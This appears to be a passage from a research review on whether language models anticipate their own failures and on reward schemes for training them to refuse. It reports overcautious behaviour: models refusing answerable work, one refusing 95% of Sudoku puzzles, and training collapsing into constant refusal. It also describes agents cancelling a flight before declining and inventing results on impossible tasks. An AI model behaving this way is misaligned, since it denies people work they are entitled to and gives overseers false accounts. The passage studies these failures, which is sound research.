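Zhang and colleagues also divided the reasoning into stages and tracked how often each type of phrase occurred. In successful attempts, confident phrases increased at an accelerating rate. In failed attempts, uncertain phrases dominated and then levelled off. For GPT-oss-20B, the first 2% of the reasoning was enough for this difference to predict failure well.

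The researchers could predict the outcome even earlier from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They took the hidden state at the last token of each question, before any reasoning, and trained a linear classifier to separate the questions the model would solve from those it would not. The classifier was right for 97% to 99% of the test questions.

That accuracy may overstate how much information a model has about its own limits. The questions came from contests of different difficulty, so a classifier could do well by recognising the kind of problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may partly reflect difficulty. The contests are also short, with only 30 AIME questions a year. A harder test would be to predict which of two equally difficult problems a particular model will solve.

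The signal is useful even if it reflects only difficulty. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that stops the reasoning when failure looks likely and asks for a brief outline of an approach instead. Monitoring either the phrases or the hidden states reduced token use by 63% to 94% and largely preserved accuracy.

### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Models' self-ratings may also be more useful when researchers ask about something other than confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales, including effort, ability and pleasantness. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best scale for each model had an AUROC 7 to 9 points higher than confidence did. Some of that gain comes from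 picking the best of seven scales after seeing the results, but effort was most often the best and was especially informative on reasoning tasks. Confidence and ability were better for factual recall.

The researchers then tested whether such ratings could improve refusals. The models considered the expected effort before each hard task and could decline it. A separate run with forced answers showed which tasks they would have failed. The published scores allow an estimate of refusal recall and capability loss, on the assumption that the model's answers would receive the same grades in both runs:

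| Model | Refusal recall, no reflection | Refusal recall, reflecting on effort | Capability loss, no reflection | Capability loss, reflecting on effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 43% | 3% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28% | 41% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 24% | 27% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2% | 4% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

These rates are approximate because they use one forced answer per task instead of a solve rate. All four models answered most of the tasks they would have failed, even after reflecting on effort. Claude's refusals improved the most. Gemini almost never declined, although its ratings before each task helped predict its failures. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that Gemini and the open models tested did not turn informative estimates into refusals. For Gemini at least, a large part of the problem seems to be a wrong decision rule, whereas Barkan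 and colleagues found inflated forecasts.

### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the question

A low chance of success can mean that the model lacks an answer or that the question has none. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether one signal can detect both cases. He gave five open models (2 to 14 billion parameters) a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. For each model, he trained one classifier on the probabilities of its answer tokens and another on its hidden states.

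The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.64 to 0.84) but barely separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones (0.54 to 0.67). The hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.99). A refusal rule based on token probabilities alone would therefore miss many unanswerable questions that the model answers fluently.

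Much of that near-perfect result comes from the wording of the questions. A classifier that used only the words reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false premise. There the word-only classifier scored 0.59, the token probabilities 0.50 to 0.58, and the trained hidden-state classifiers 0.69 to 0.73. Asking the models directly whether a question's premise was sound gave at most 0.67. The hidden states still contained information that the answers did not, but much less than the first test suggested.

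When Wagner instructed a model to check premises before answering, the model challenged sound premises as well as false ones. The instruction made it more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Using the hidden-state classifier to decide when to give the instruction tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

### Agents that notice the obstacle

An AI agent can search for information as well as answer or refuse. In *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen3 models difficult science questions and let them search the web. The models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. On the hardest Countdown puzzles, Qwen3-32B refused unsolvable puzzles only about 20 points more often than solvable ones. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a model's uncertainty may affect its behavior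 more when it can search than when it can only answer or refuse. The search gap could also understate how well the models' searching tracks what they can't answer unaided, because a question counts as right if a search led to the correct answer.

Several 2026 benchmarks measure what agents recognise separately from what they do. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) first asks an agent which tools a task requires, without letting it use them, and then records which ones it uses when working freely. *MIRROR* (2026) reports a "knowing-doing gap" on 597 agent tasks. External constraints on what the agent could do reduced the measured failures by about 70% on average across five models, and *MIRROR* concludes that such constraints are a better route to safe agents than improved self-knowledge.

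*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures for a recent model. It tested GPT-5.5 on computer tasks that were impossible or unjustified as stated, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84%). It handled only 26 (41%) fully correctly, meaning that it invented no result, formally abandoned the task and gave the right reason. Some of the gap may be because GPT-5.5 failed to follow the reporting procedure. The tasks were also unanswerable as stated rather than too difficult for GPT-5.5, so the study shows a gap between recognising an obstacle and acting on it, but not how well GPT-5.5 predicts its own solve rates.

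An agent can also recognise too late that it should decline. *AgentAbstain* reports that some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and only then declined to continue. The final message looks like a warranted refusal, but the traveller has already lost the seat. When actions are irreversible, researchers have to record when an agent stops as well as whether it does.

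Chen, Hayashi and colleagues tried to close the gap without retraining the model. They used an automated search to revise the agent's harness, which is their term for its prompts, control flow and stopping rules. When the search rewarded only correct handling of blocked tasks, the share handled correctly rose from 45% to 94% on the computer tasks used in the search. In a separate set of customer-service tasks, the agent handled 8 of 32 new blocked tasks correctly both before and after adopting the harness chosen this way, while the number of new feasible tasks it completed fell from 19 to 9 out of 32. With a harness chosen for performance on both kinds of task, the agent completed 19 of the feasible tasks and handled 10 of the blocked ones correctly, though the increase from 8 to 10 could easily be due to chance.

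## What happens to both errors when models are trained to refuse

Training can reduce over-confidence by shifting a model's bias (c) towards refusing, but this also raises over-conservatism. It can also reduce over-confidence by improving the model's discrimination (d′), which can lower both errors. Either change could reduce wrong answers, so a fair test also has to count the right answers lost to refusals.

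### Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on about 79,000 trivia questions. They paired each "known" question with one of the model's own correct answers and each "unknown" question with a fixed refusal sentence. In the test results given earlier, the trained model refused over-conservatively in 19.2% of responses and answered wrongly in only 6.0%, the reverse of Qwen3-32B's pattern on Countdown.

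The ten-out-of-ten labelling rule probably explains much of this caution. A model that learns these labels well and always gives its most likely response will refuse a question whenever it would more likely than not get at least one of ten attempts wrong. But the 19.2% were needless refusals by any threshold, because the original model had answered those questions correctly all ten times.

Training the same model on labels made for other models shows how strongly the labels affect bias. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat, two models of similar size, produced label sets with many more refusals. The rates below follow from the published outcomes and the model's own test labels, 45% of which were "known":

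| Source of training labels | Over-conservative refusals | Wrong answers | Refusal recall | Capability loss | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 19.2% | 6.0% | 84% | 43% | 1.18 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.7% | 3.3% | 92% | 61% | 1.13 | −0.85 |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 36.4% | 1.7% | 97% | 81% | 0.95 | −1.35 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs labels based on its own knowledge, but the d′ values support this only weakly. With borrowed labels, discrimination fell a little, while the bias towards refusing roughly doubled or tripled. Most of the damage came from how many refusals the borrowed labels contained rather than from whose knowledge they described.

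Larger models were less likely to refuse questions they could answer. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused such questions 17.5% of the time and answered wrongly 7.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% and 8.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Larger models can answer more questions correctly, so their training labels contain fewer refusals. Cheng and colleagues also chose the 70B model differently, taking the last saved version because the one with the lowest validation loss tended to refuse many questions it could answer. If every right answer counts as solvable and every wrong one as unsolvable, d′ rises only from 1.45 for the 7B model to 1.60 for the 70B, while c moves from −0.48 to 0.21.

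Preference training partly fixed the problem. The model learned from pairs of responses in which a right answer was preferred to a refusal on known questions, and a refusal was preferred to a wrong answer on unknown ones. With direct preference optimization (DPO), a common preference-training method, right answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of responses, and refusal recall fell from 84% to 70%. The main results table combines the two kinds of error, so capability loss has to be estimated. If about a third of the DPO model's answers to unknown questions were right, as with the fine-tuned model, its capability loss would be about 24%, its d′ would be 1.2 (almost unchanged), and its c would be close to 0.

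The results on Natural Questions also fit a change in bias. Only 25% of those questions were known, so a model that answers more readily should do worse there. The DPO model had a higher truthful rate than the ordinary fine-tuned model on TriviaQA, but a lower one on Natural Questions (66.5% against 69.9%).

However, fine-tuning seems to have improved discrimination somewhat as well as adding caution. When Cheng and colleagues only told the original model to say "I don't know" where appropriate, it refused 54% of the unknown questions. Its d′ was at most about 1.05, even on the generous assumption that none of its right answers were lucky guesses. The mix of labels used in fine-tuning then determined how the model used its improved discrimination.

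### Rewriting failed attempts as refusals

Guan and colleagues trained models on Countdown with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Standard reinforcement learning gives refusals and wrong answers the same reward, so a model gains nothing by refusing. Their method, CaRL (capability-aligned reinforcement learning), instead uses the rewards of +1, 0 and −1 introduced earlier.

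These rewards have no effect on refusals if the model never refuses during training. CaRL therefore creates a refusal from every failed attempt. It keeps the reasoning up to the final answer, inserts an apology for not solving the problem, and has the model summarise how far it got. CaRL adds this rewritten response to the training data with a reward of 0, alongside the original failure, which has a reward of −1.

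This can teach the model a threshold for refusing. The model makes 16 attempts at each puzzle, and the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), favours responses that score above the group's average. If 4 attempts succeed and 12 fail, the 12 rewritten refusals bring the group to 28 responses, with an average score of (4 − 12)/28 = −0.29. A refusal scores 0, which is above the average, so training makes refusing more likely. If 12 succeed and 4 fail, the average is 8/20 = 0.40, and refusing becomes less likely. The change comes at a success rate of one half, the same threshold as in the labels.

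The training set had 1,000 puzzles at each of three sizes (four, six and eight numbers) and no Sudoku. The results for Qwen3-8B below are percentages of all responses. "Supervised fine-tuning" means training on a fixed collection of correct solutions and valid refusals.

| Training | Countdown: right | Wrong | Refused | Sudoku: right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 | 46.9 | 47.5 | 5.6 |
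| Standard reinforcement learning | 64.1 | 35.6 | 0.3 | 43.3 | 48.4 | 8.4 |
| CaRL's rewards, no rewritten refusals | 62.7 | 36.8 | 0.5 | 44.6 | 47.6 | 7.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.1 | 6.9 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 95.3 |
| CaRL | 61.0 | 2.7 | 36.3 | 46.3 | 23.1 | 30.6 |

Some refusal rates in the table above differ from the published ones. The mismatch noted earlier for the untrained models on Sudoku affects every Sudoku row except supervised fine-tuning, for both model sizes, so the table uses the refusal rates that the other published columns imply. For CaRL on Sudoku, this is 30.6% instead of the printed 36.6%. Two Countdown rows for the 8B model have a smaller mismatch. The printed refusal rates would give futile rates of 13.8% for supervised fine-tuning and 4.7% for CaRL, but the paper reports 17% and 7%, which match the corrected refusal rates.

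Standard reinforcement learning almost eliminated refusals on Countdown. Supervised fine-tuning looked good on Countdown but failed on Sudoku, where the model refused 95% of the puzzles and solved none. Its futile rate on Sudoku was only 5%, far better than CaRL's 43%, because that rate doesn't count needless refusals. The reliability score also reflects little of this failure. The fine-tuned model scored 0.476, while the model trained with standard reinforcement learning scored 0.474 despite solving 43% of the puzzles.

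Training with CaRL's rewards but without the rewritten refusals had opposite effects on the two model sizes. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing on Countdown, while Qwen3-14B refused 24.6% of the puzzles and answered only 7.2% wrongly. Guan and colleagues attribute the 8B failure to a shortage of refusals to learn from. But the 8B model refused more often than the 14B model before training, at least with the prompt used for testing, so a shortage alone doesn't explain the difference.

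With the full CaRL method, Qwen3-14B solved 67.3% of the Countdown puzzles and gave wrong answers to 0.25%. On Sudoku, its wrong answers fell from 39.6% to 19.6%, but its accuracy also fell, from 50.8% to 44.9%. Standard reinforcement learning lowered Sudoku accuracy to 43.6% without a comparable rise in refusals, so some of CaRL's drop in accuracy may come from lost ability rather than over-conservatism.

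### Did CaRL make models over-conservative?

Guan and colleagues do not report the four outcomes after training, so capability loss has to be estimated from accuracy. The 8B model trained with standard reinforcement learning solved 64.1% of the Countdown puzzles and hardly ever refused. If the CaRL model could have solved as many, about 3 of the 36 puzzles it refused per hundred were ones it could have solved. Its capability loss, counted by single responses, would be about 5%, and its refusal recall about 92%.

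More caution alone could not have produced these figures. A d′ of 1.5 is about the middle of the range estimated for Qwen3-32B across all puzzle sizes. At that d′, a model that refused 92% of the puzzles it would fail would also refuse nearly half of those it would solve. CaRL's accuracy would then have fallen sharply, but it rose slightly.

CaRL may have improved the model's reporting of failures rather than its ability to predict them. In Countdown, a model can calculate whether its expression equals the target. The untrained model often calculated that its expression missed the target but gave it anyway. Every rewritten refusal follows reasoning that failed, so CaRL teaches the model to report a failure it can already detect. This is useful, but it is easier than predicting failure and may not work as well where answers are hard to check.

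Such refusals also show a limit of the four outcomes. Suppose a model tries every puzzle, answers if it finds a solution, and refuses otherwise. On a puzzle with a solve rate of 0.7, it would refuse 30% of the time, and each refusal would count as over-conservative because the puzzle is solvable, even though the model never withheld a right answer. If solve rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, this ideal model would have a refusal recall of 75% and a capability loss of 25%. When models refuse after an attempt, researchers therefore also need to know whether that attempt succeeded.

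The Sudoku results are evidence that the habit transfers, though less completely than Guan and colleagues suggest. They take the similar refusal rates on Countdown and Sudoku as a sign that the model learned its real limits. But the model failed to solve 39% of the Countdown puzzles and 54% of the Sudokus, so similar refusal rates would mean it refused a smaller share of its failures on Sudoku. With the corrected figures, it refused 93% of its Countdown failures and 57% of its Sudoku failures.

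On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, CaRL reduced accuracy from 59.9% to 58.3% and wrong answers from 40% to 23%. The reliability score implies that the model refused about 19% of the questions. Each question has four options, so random guesses on the refused questions would have added nearly 5 points to accuracy, which makes a loss of only 1.6 points surprising. Training may have improved the model's other answers slightly, or the difference may be chance.

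### Impossible puzzles and hard ones

CaRL uses one kind of refusal for everything. UnsolvableRL, the training method of Peng and colleagues, distinguishes impossible problems from those beyond the model's ability and includes the penalty of −0.5 for wrongly calling a problem impossible. They trained on 348 problems with a solution and 289 without.

In separate runs of 120 training steps, they left out the impossible problems or the penalty. The table shows the share of impossible problems that each model recognised and how often it said that a problem was beyond its capabilities:

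| Model | Training problems | Penalty | Impossible problems recognised | "Beyond my capabilities" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | – | 41.7% | 3.1% |
| | Solvable only | No | 68.8% | 10.6% |
| | Solvable only | Yes | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| | Both kinds | Yes | 74.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama3-8B | None | – | 34.6% | 34.5% |
| | Solvable only | No | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| | Both kinds | Yes | 46.3% | 7.3% |

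If every training problem has a solution, a model is never rewarded for answering "impossible." With the penalty added, it is punished every time it does so, and Qwen3-1.7B almost stopped giving that answer. Without the penalty, its recognition of impossible problems had risen, so the collapse on this model came from combining the penalty with solvable-only training. Llama3-8B's recognition collapsed even without the penalty, and its refusals on grounds of ability fell just as sharply.

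Training on unanswerable questions has produced the same result. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model to decline questions with missing or contradictory information and to explain what was wrong. With unanswerable questions in the training data, the model refused 68.1% of the unanswerable test questions and 20.4% of the answerable ones. Without them, it refused 4.4% and 0.5%. Accuracy on answerable questions was 57.2% with the unanswerable training questions and 67.5% without them. That drop is about half the size of the rise in refusals of answerable questions, so about half of those extra refusals may have replaced right answers.

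Liang and colleagues also varied the penalty for refusing an answerable question. Without a penalty, the model refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions and 36.2% of answerable ones, a d′ of 1.28. With a penalty of 1, it refused 68.1% and 20.4%, as reported above, a d′ of 1.30. The penalty therefore reduced false refusals by making the model less inclined to refuse overall, and barely changed how well it distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions.

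A high recognition rate for impossible problems can likewise reflect a bias towards calling problems impossible. After full training, Qwen3-1.7B recognised 95% of the impossible easy mazes but solved none of the ordinary ones. A model that called every maze impossible would do about as well. Qwen3-4B made real gains on both, going from recognising 56% of the impossible easy mazes to 99%, and from solving 33% of the ordinary ones to 97%.

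For refusals on grounds of ability, Peng and colleagues use a reward that depends on how often the model solves the puzzle:

refusal reward = λ · (τ − β)

Here β is the share of correct responses among the 12 sampled for that puzzle, τ is a target accuracy, and λ sets the size of the reward. A refusal earns a positive reward only if β is below τ. The target rises from 0.4 towards 1 during training so that refusals can still earn a positive reward as the model improves.

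The target is not the solve rate at which refusing pays. An attempt earns p on average, so if the model seldom refuses, refusing is better only when

p < λτ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, this limit is 0.2 at the start and 0.44 after the 320 steps of the final training run, when τ has reached 0.88. The reward therefore favours refusing less than one would expect from τ.

The reward also has the circularity described earlier, because β counts refusals as failures. If the model rarely refuses a puzzle with a solve rate of 0.8 late in training, β is 0.8 and a refusal earns only 0.08, again with λ = 1. If the model refuses that puzzle nearly every time, β is close to 0 and a refusal earns almost 0.88, more than an attempt would, so a habit of needless refusal could sustain itself. Computing β from forced answers would remove this risk.

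The trained models showed little sign of this trap. Qwen3-4B's rate of refusing problems as beyond its ability rose only from 5.9% to 6.9%. Nearly all of these refusals were on Hamiltonian paths and cycles, where it had often refused before training. It never refused an AIME problem for this reason, although it failed about 30% of the solvable ones. UnsolvableRL made Qwen3-4B much better at spotting impossible puzzles but did little to reduce its overconfidence on hard ones.

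### How a reward for refusing can end in constant refusal

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite failure, in which a model learns to refuse everything. The reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value c for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". (This c is different from the measure of bias above.) CaRL's rewards correspond to c = 0.5 on this scale.

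They first tried these rewards on a small network that moves through mazes. It could head for a goal, which was always reachable within the time limit, or for a safe square that was much easier to reach. With c = 0.4 and GRPO, the algorithm behind both CaRL and UnsolvableRL, the network soon went to the safe square every time. The same happened with RLOO, a related method, for every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards. At 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. It kept heading for a mixture of the two only when c was around 0.2, close to its initial success rate.

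The network's early choice was reasonable. If it reaches the goal 20% of the time and the safe square gives a reward of 0.4, the safe square is the better option. But once the network stops heading for the goal, it no longer learns how to reach it. Researchers who measured its solve rate after the collapse might conclude that its refusals were warranted, even though better training would have enabled it to solve the mazes.

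More training does not repair the collapse. Ordinary methods maximise the expected reward, p_S + c · p_F, where p_S, p_F and p_E are the probabilities of success, fallback and error. Each update gets smaller as the model does anything other than fall back less often. Suppose a model has three options, whose probabilities come from three adjustable scores. If it succeeds 1% of the time, falls back 98% and errs 1%, and c is 0.4, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the success score is about 0.006.

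Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) · log p_S + c · log(1 − p_E)

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so it always pushes the model back towards trying. In the same three-option example, the push towards success is 0.59, about a hundred times stronger. The second term discourages errors but does not distinguish success from fallback, and at c = 0 only success matters.

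The formula also implies a particular way of refusing. Suppose the model attempts a question with probability a and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The best value of a is 1 if p is at least c, and otherwise

a = (1 − c) / (1 − p)

With c = 0.8 and p = 0.2, the model should attempt the question a quarter of the time. These attempts count as over-confident under the four outcomes, but they keep the model learning. But in real training, if none of the 32 sampled responses to a question succeeds, the first term has nothing to reinforce and the second favours refusing.

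Language models showed the same contrast. With c = 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to refuse every training problem when trained with RLOO, but ended with 21% right answers and 58% refusals when trained with GracefulRL.

### Fewer errors on AIME

Arora and colleagues trained one model on maths problems with five different instructions, each linked to its own value of c. The instruction for c = 0 was to always attempt an answer, and the one for c = 0.8 was to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". Cheng and colleagues had tried a similar control, using a number in the prompt to indicate how readily the model should answer.

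On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the trained Qwen3-4B-Base model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time with the first instruction and 8.9% with the last, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The same trained model produced both results, so differences in ability or training can't explain them.

The first instruction works almost like forced answering, which allows a rough estimate of both errors. Assuming the model never refused under it, the model was right 20.9% of the time. Under the cautious instruction, it was right 17.8% of the time and refused 73.3%. Refusal recall was therefore about 89% and capability loss about 15%, for a d′ of 2.3. Random refusals at that rate would have lowered success by about 15 points instead of 3.1. Still, the 3.1-point drop is about one in seven of the model's right answers.

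This is the best evidence among these training studies that a model can refuse often and still choose well, but AIME problems differ widely in difficulty, so the model may have learned to recognise hard problems in general. The estimates are also based on single responses rather than solve rates. Sampling several forced answers to each problem would show whether the lost successes came from a few problems that the model could reliably solve or from occasional luck on many.

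In a version of Minesweeper, a reward for caution raised the success rate. The model could finish the board, hit a mine, or run out of turns safely, which counted as a fallback. A model trained with no reward for a fallback finished 67.4% of the boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. With c = 0.5, the model finished 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%. Fallbacks rose only from 15.6% to 16.6%, so the model made fewer errors by playing better, without becoming over-conservative.

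### Rewarding honest confidence instead

Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which trains a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

correct − (correct − q)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a question with solve rate p, the average reward is highest when q equals p. The model always answers during training, so it cannot collapse into refusing. Researchers turn its confidence into refusals afterwards, by withholding every answer below a chosen threshold.

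GracefulRL had a higher success rate than RLCR at the same error rate for both model sizes. This may be due more to solving problems better than to choosing better which to refuse. The comparison used the larger RLCR model from step 800, but its accuracy on AIME had peaked around step 400 and then declined, while its calibration generally kept improving. RLCR's reward may also have contributed. When the stated confidence q equals the solve rate p, the average reward is p², so raising the solve rate from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only about 0.002, compared with 0.01 under an ordinary reward for correct answers. The smaller RLCR model also gave only three confidence values (0, 0.1 and 0.2), too few to adjust the refusal threshold finely.

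RLCR makes over-conservatism easier to measure because the model produces an answer even when the threshold turns it into a refusal. Researchers can then count how many of the withheld answers were right. With CaRL, UnsolvableRL and GracefulRL, they have to ask the question again and make the model answer.
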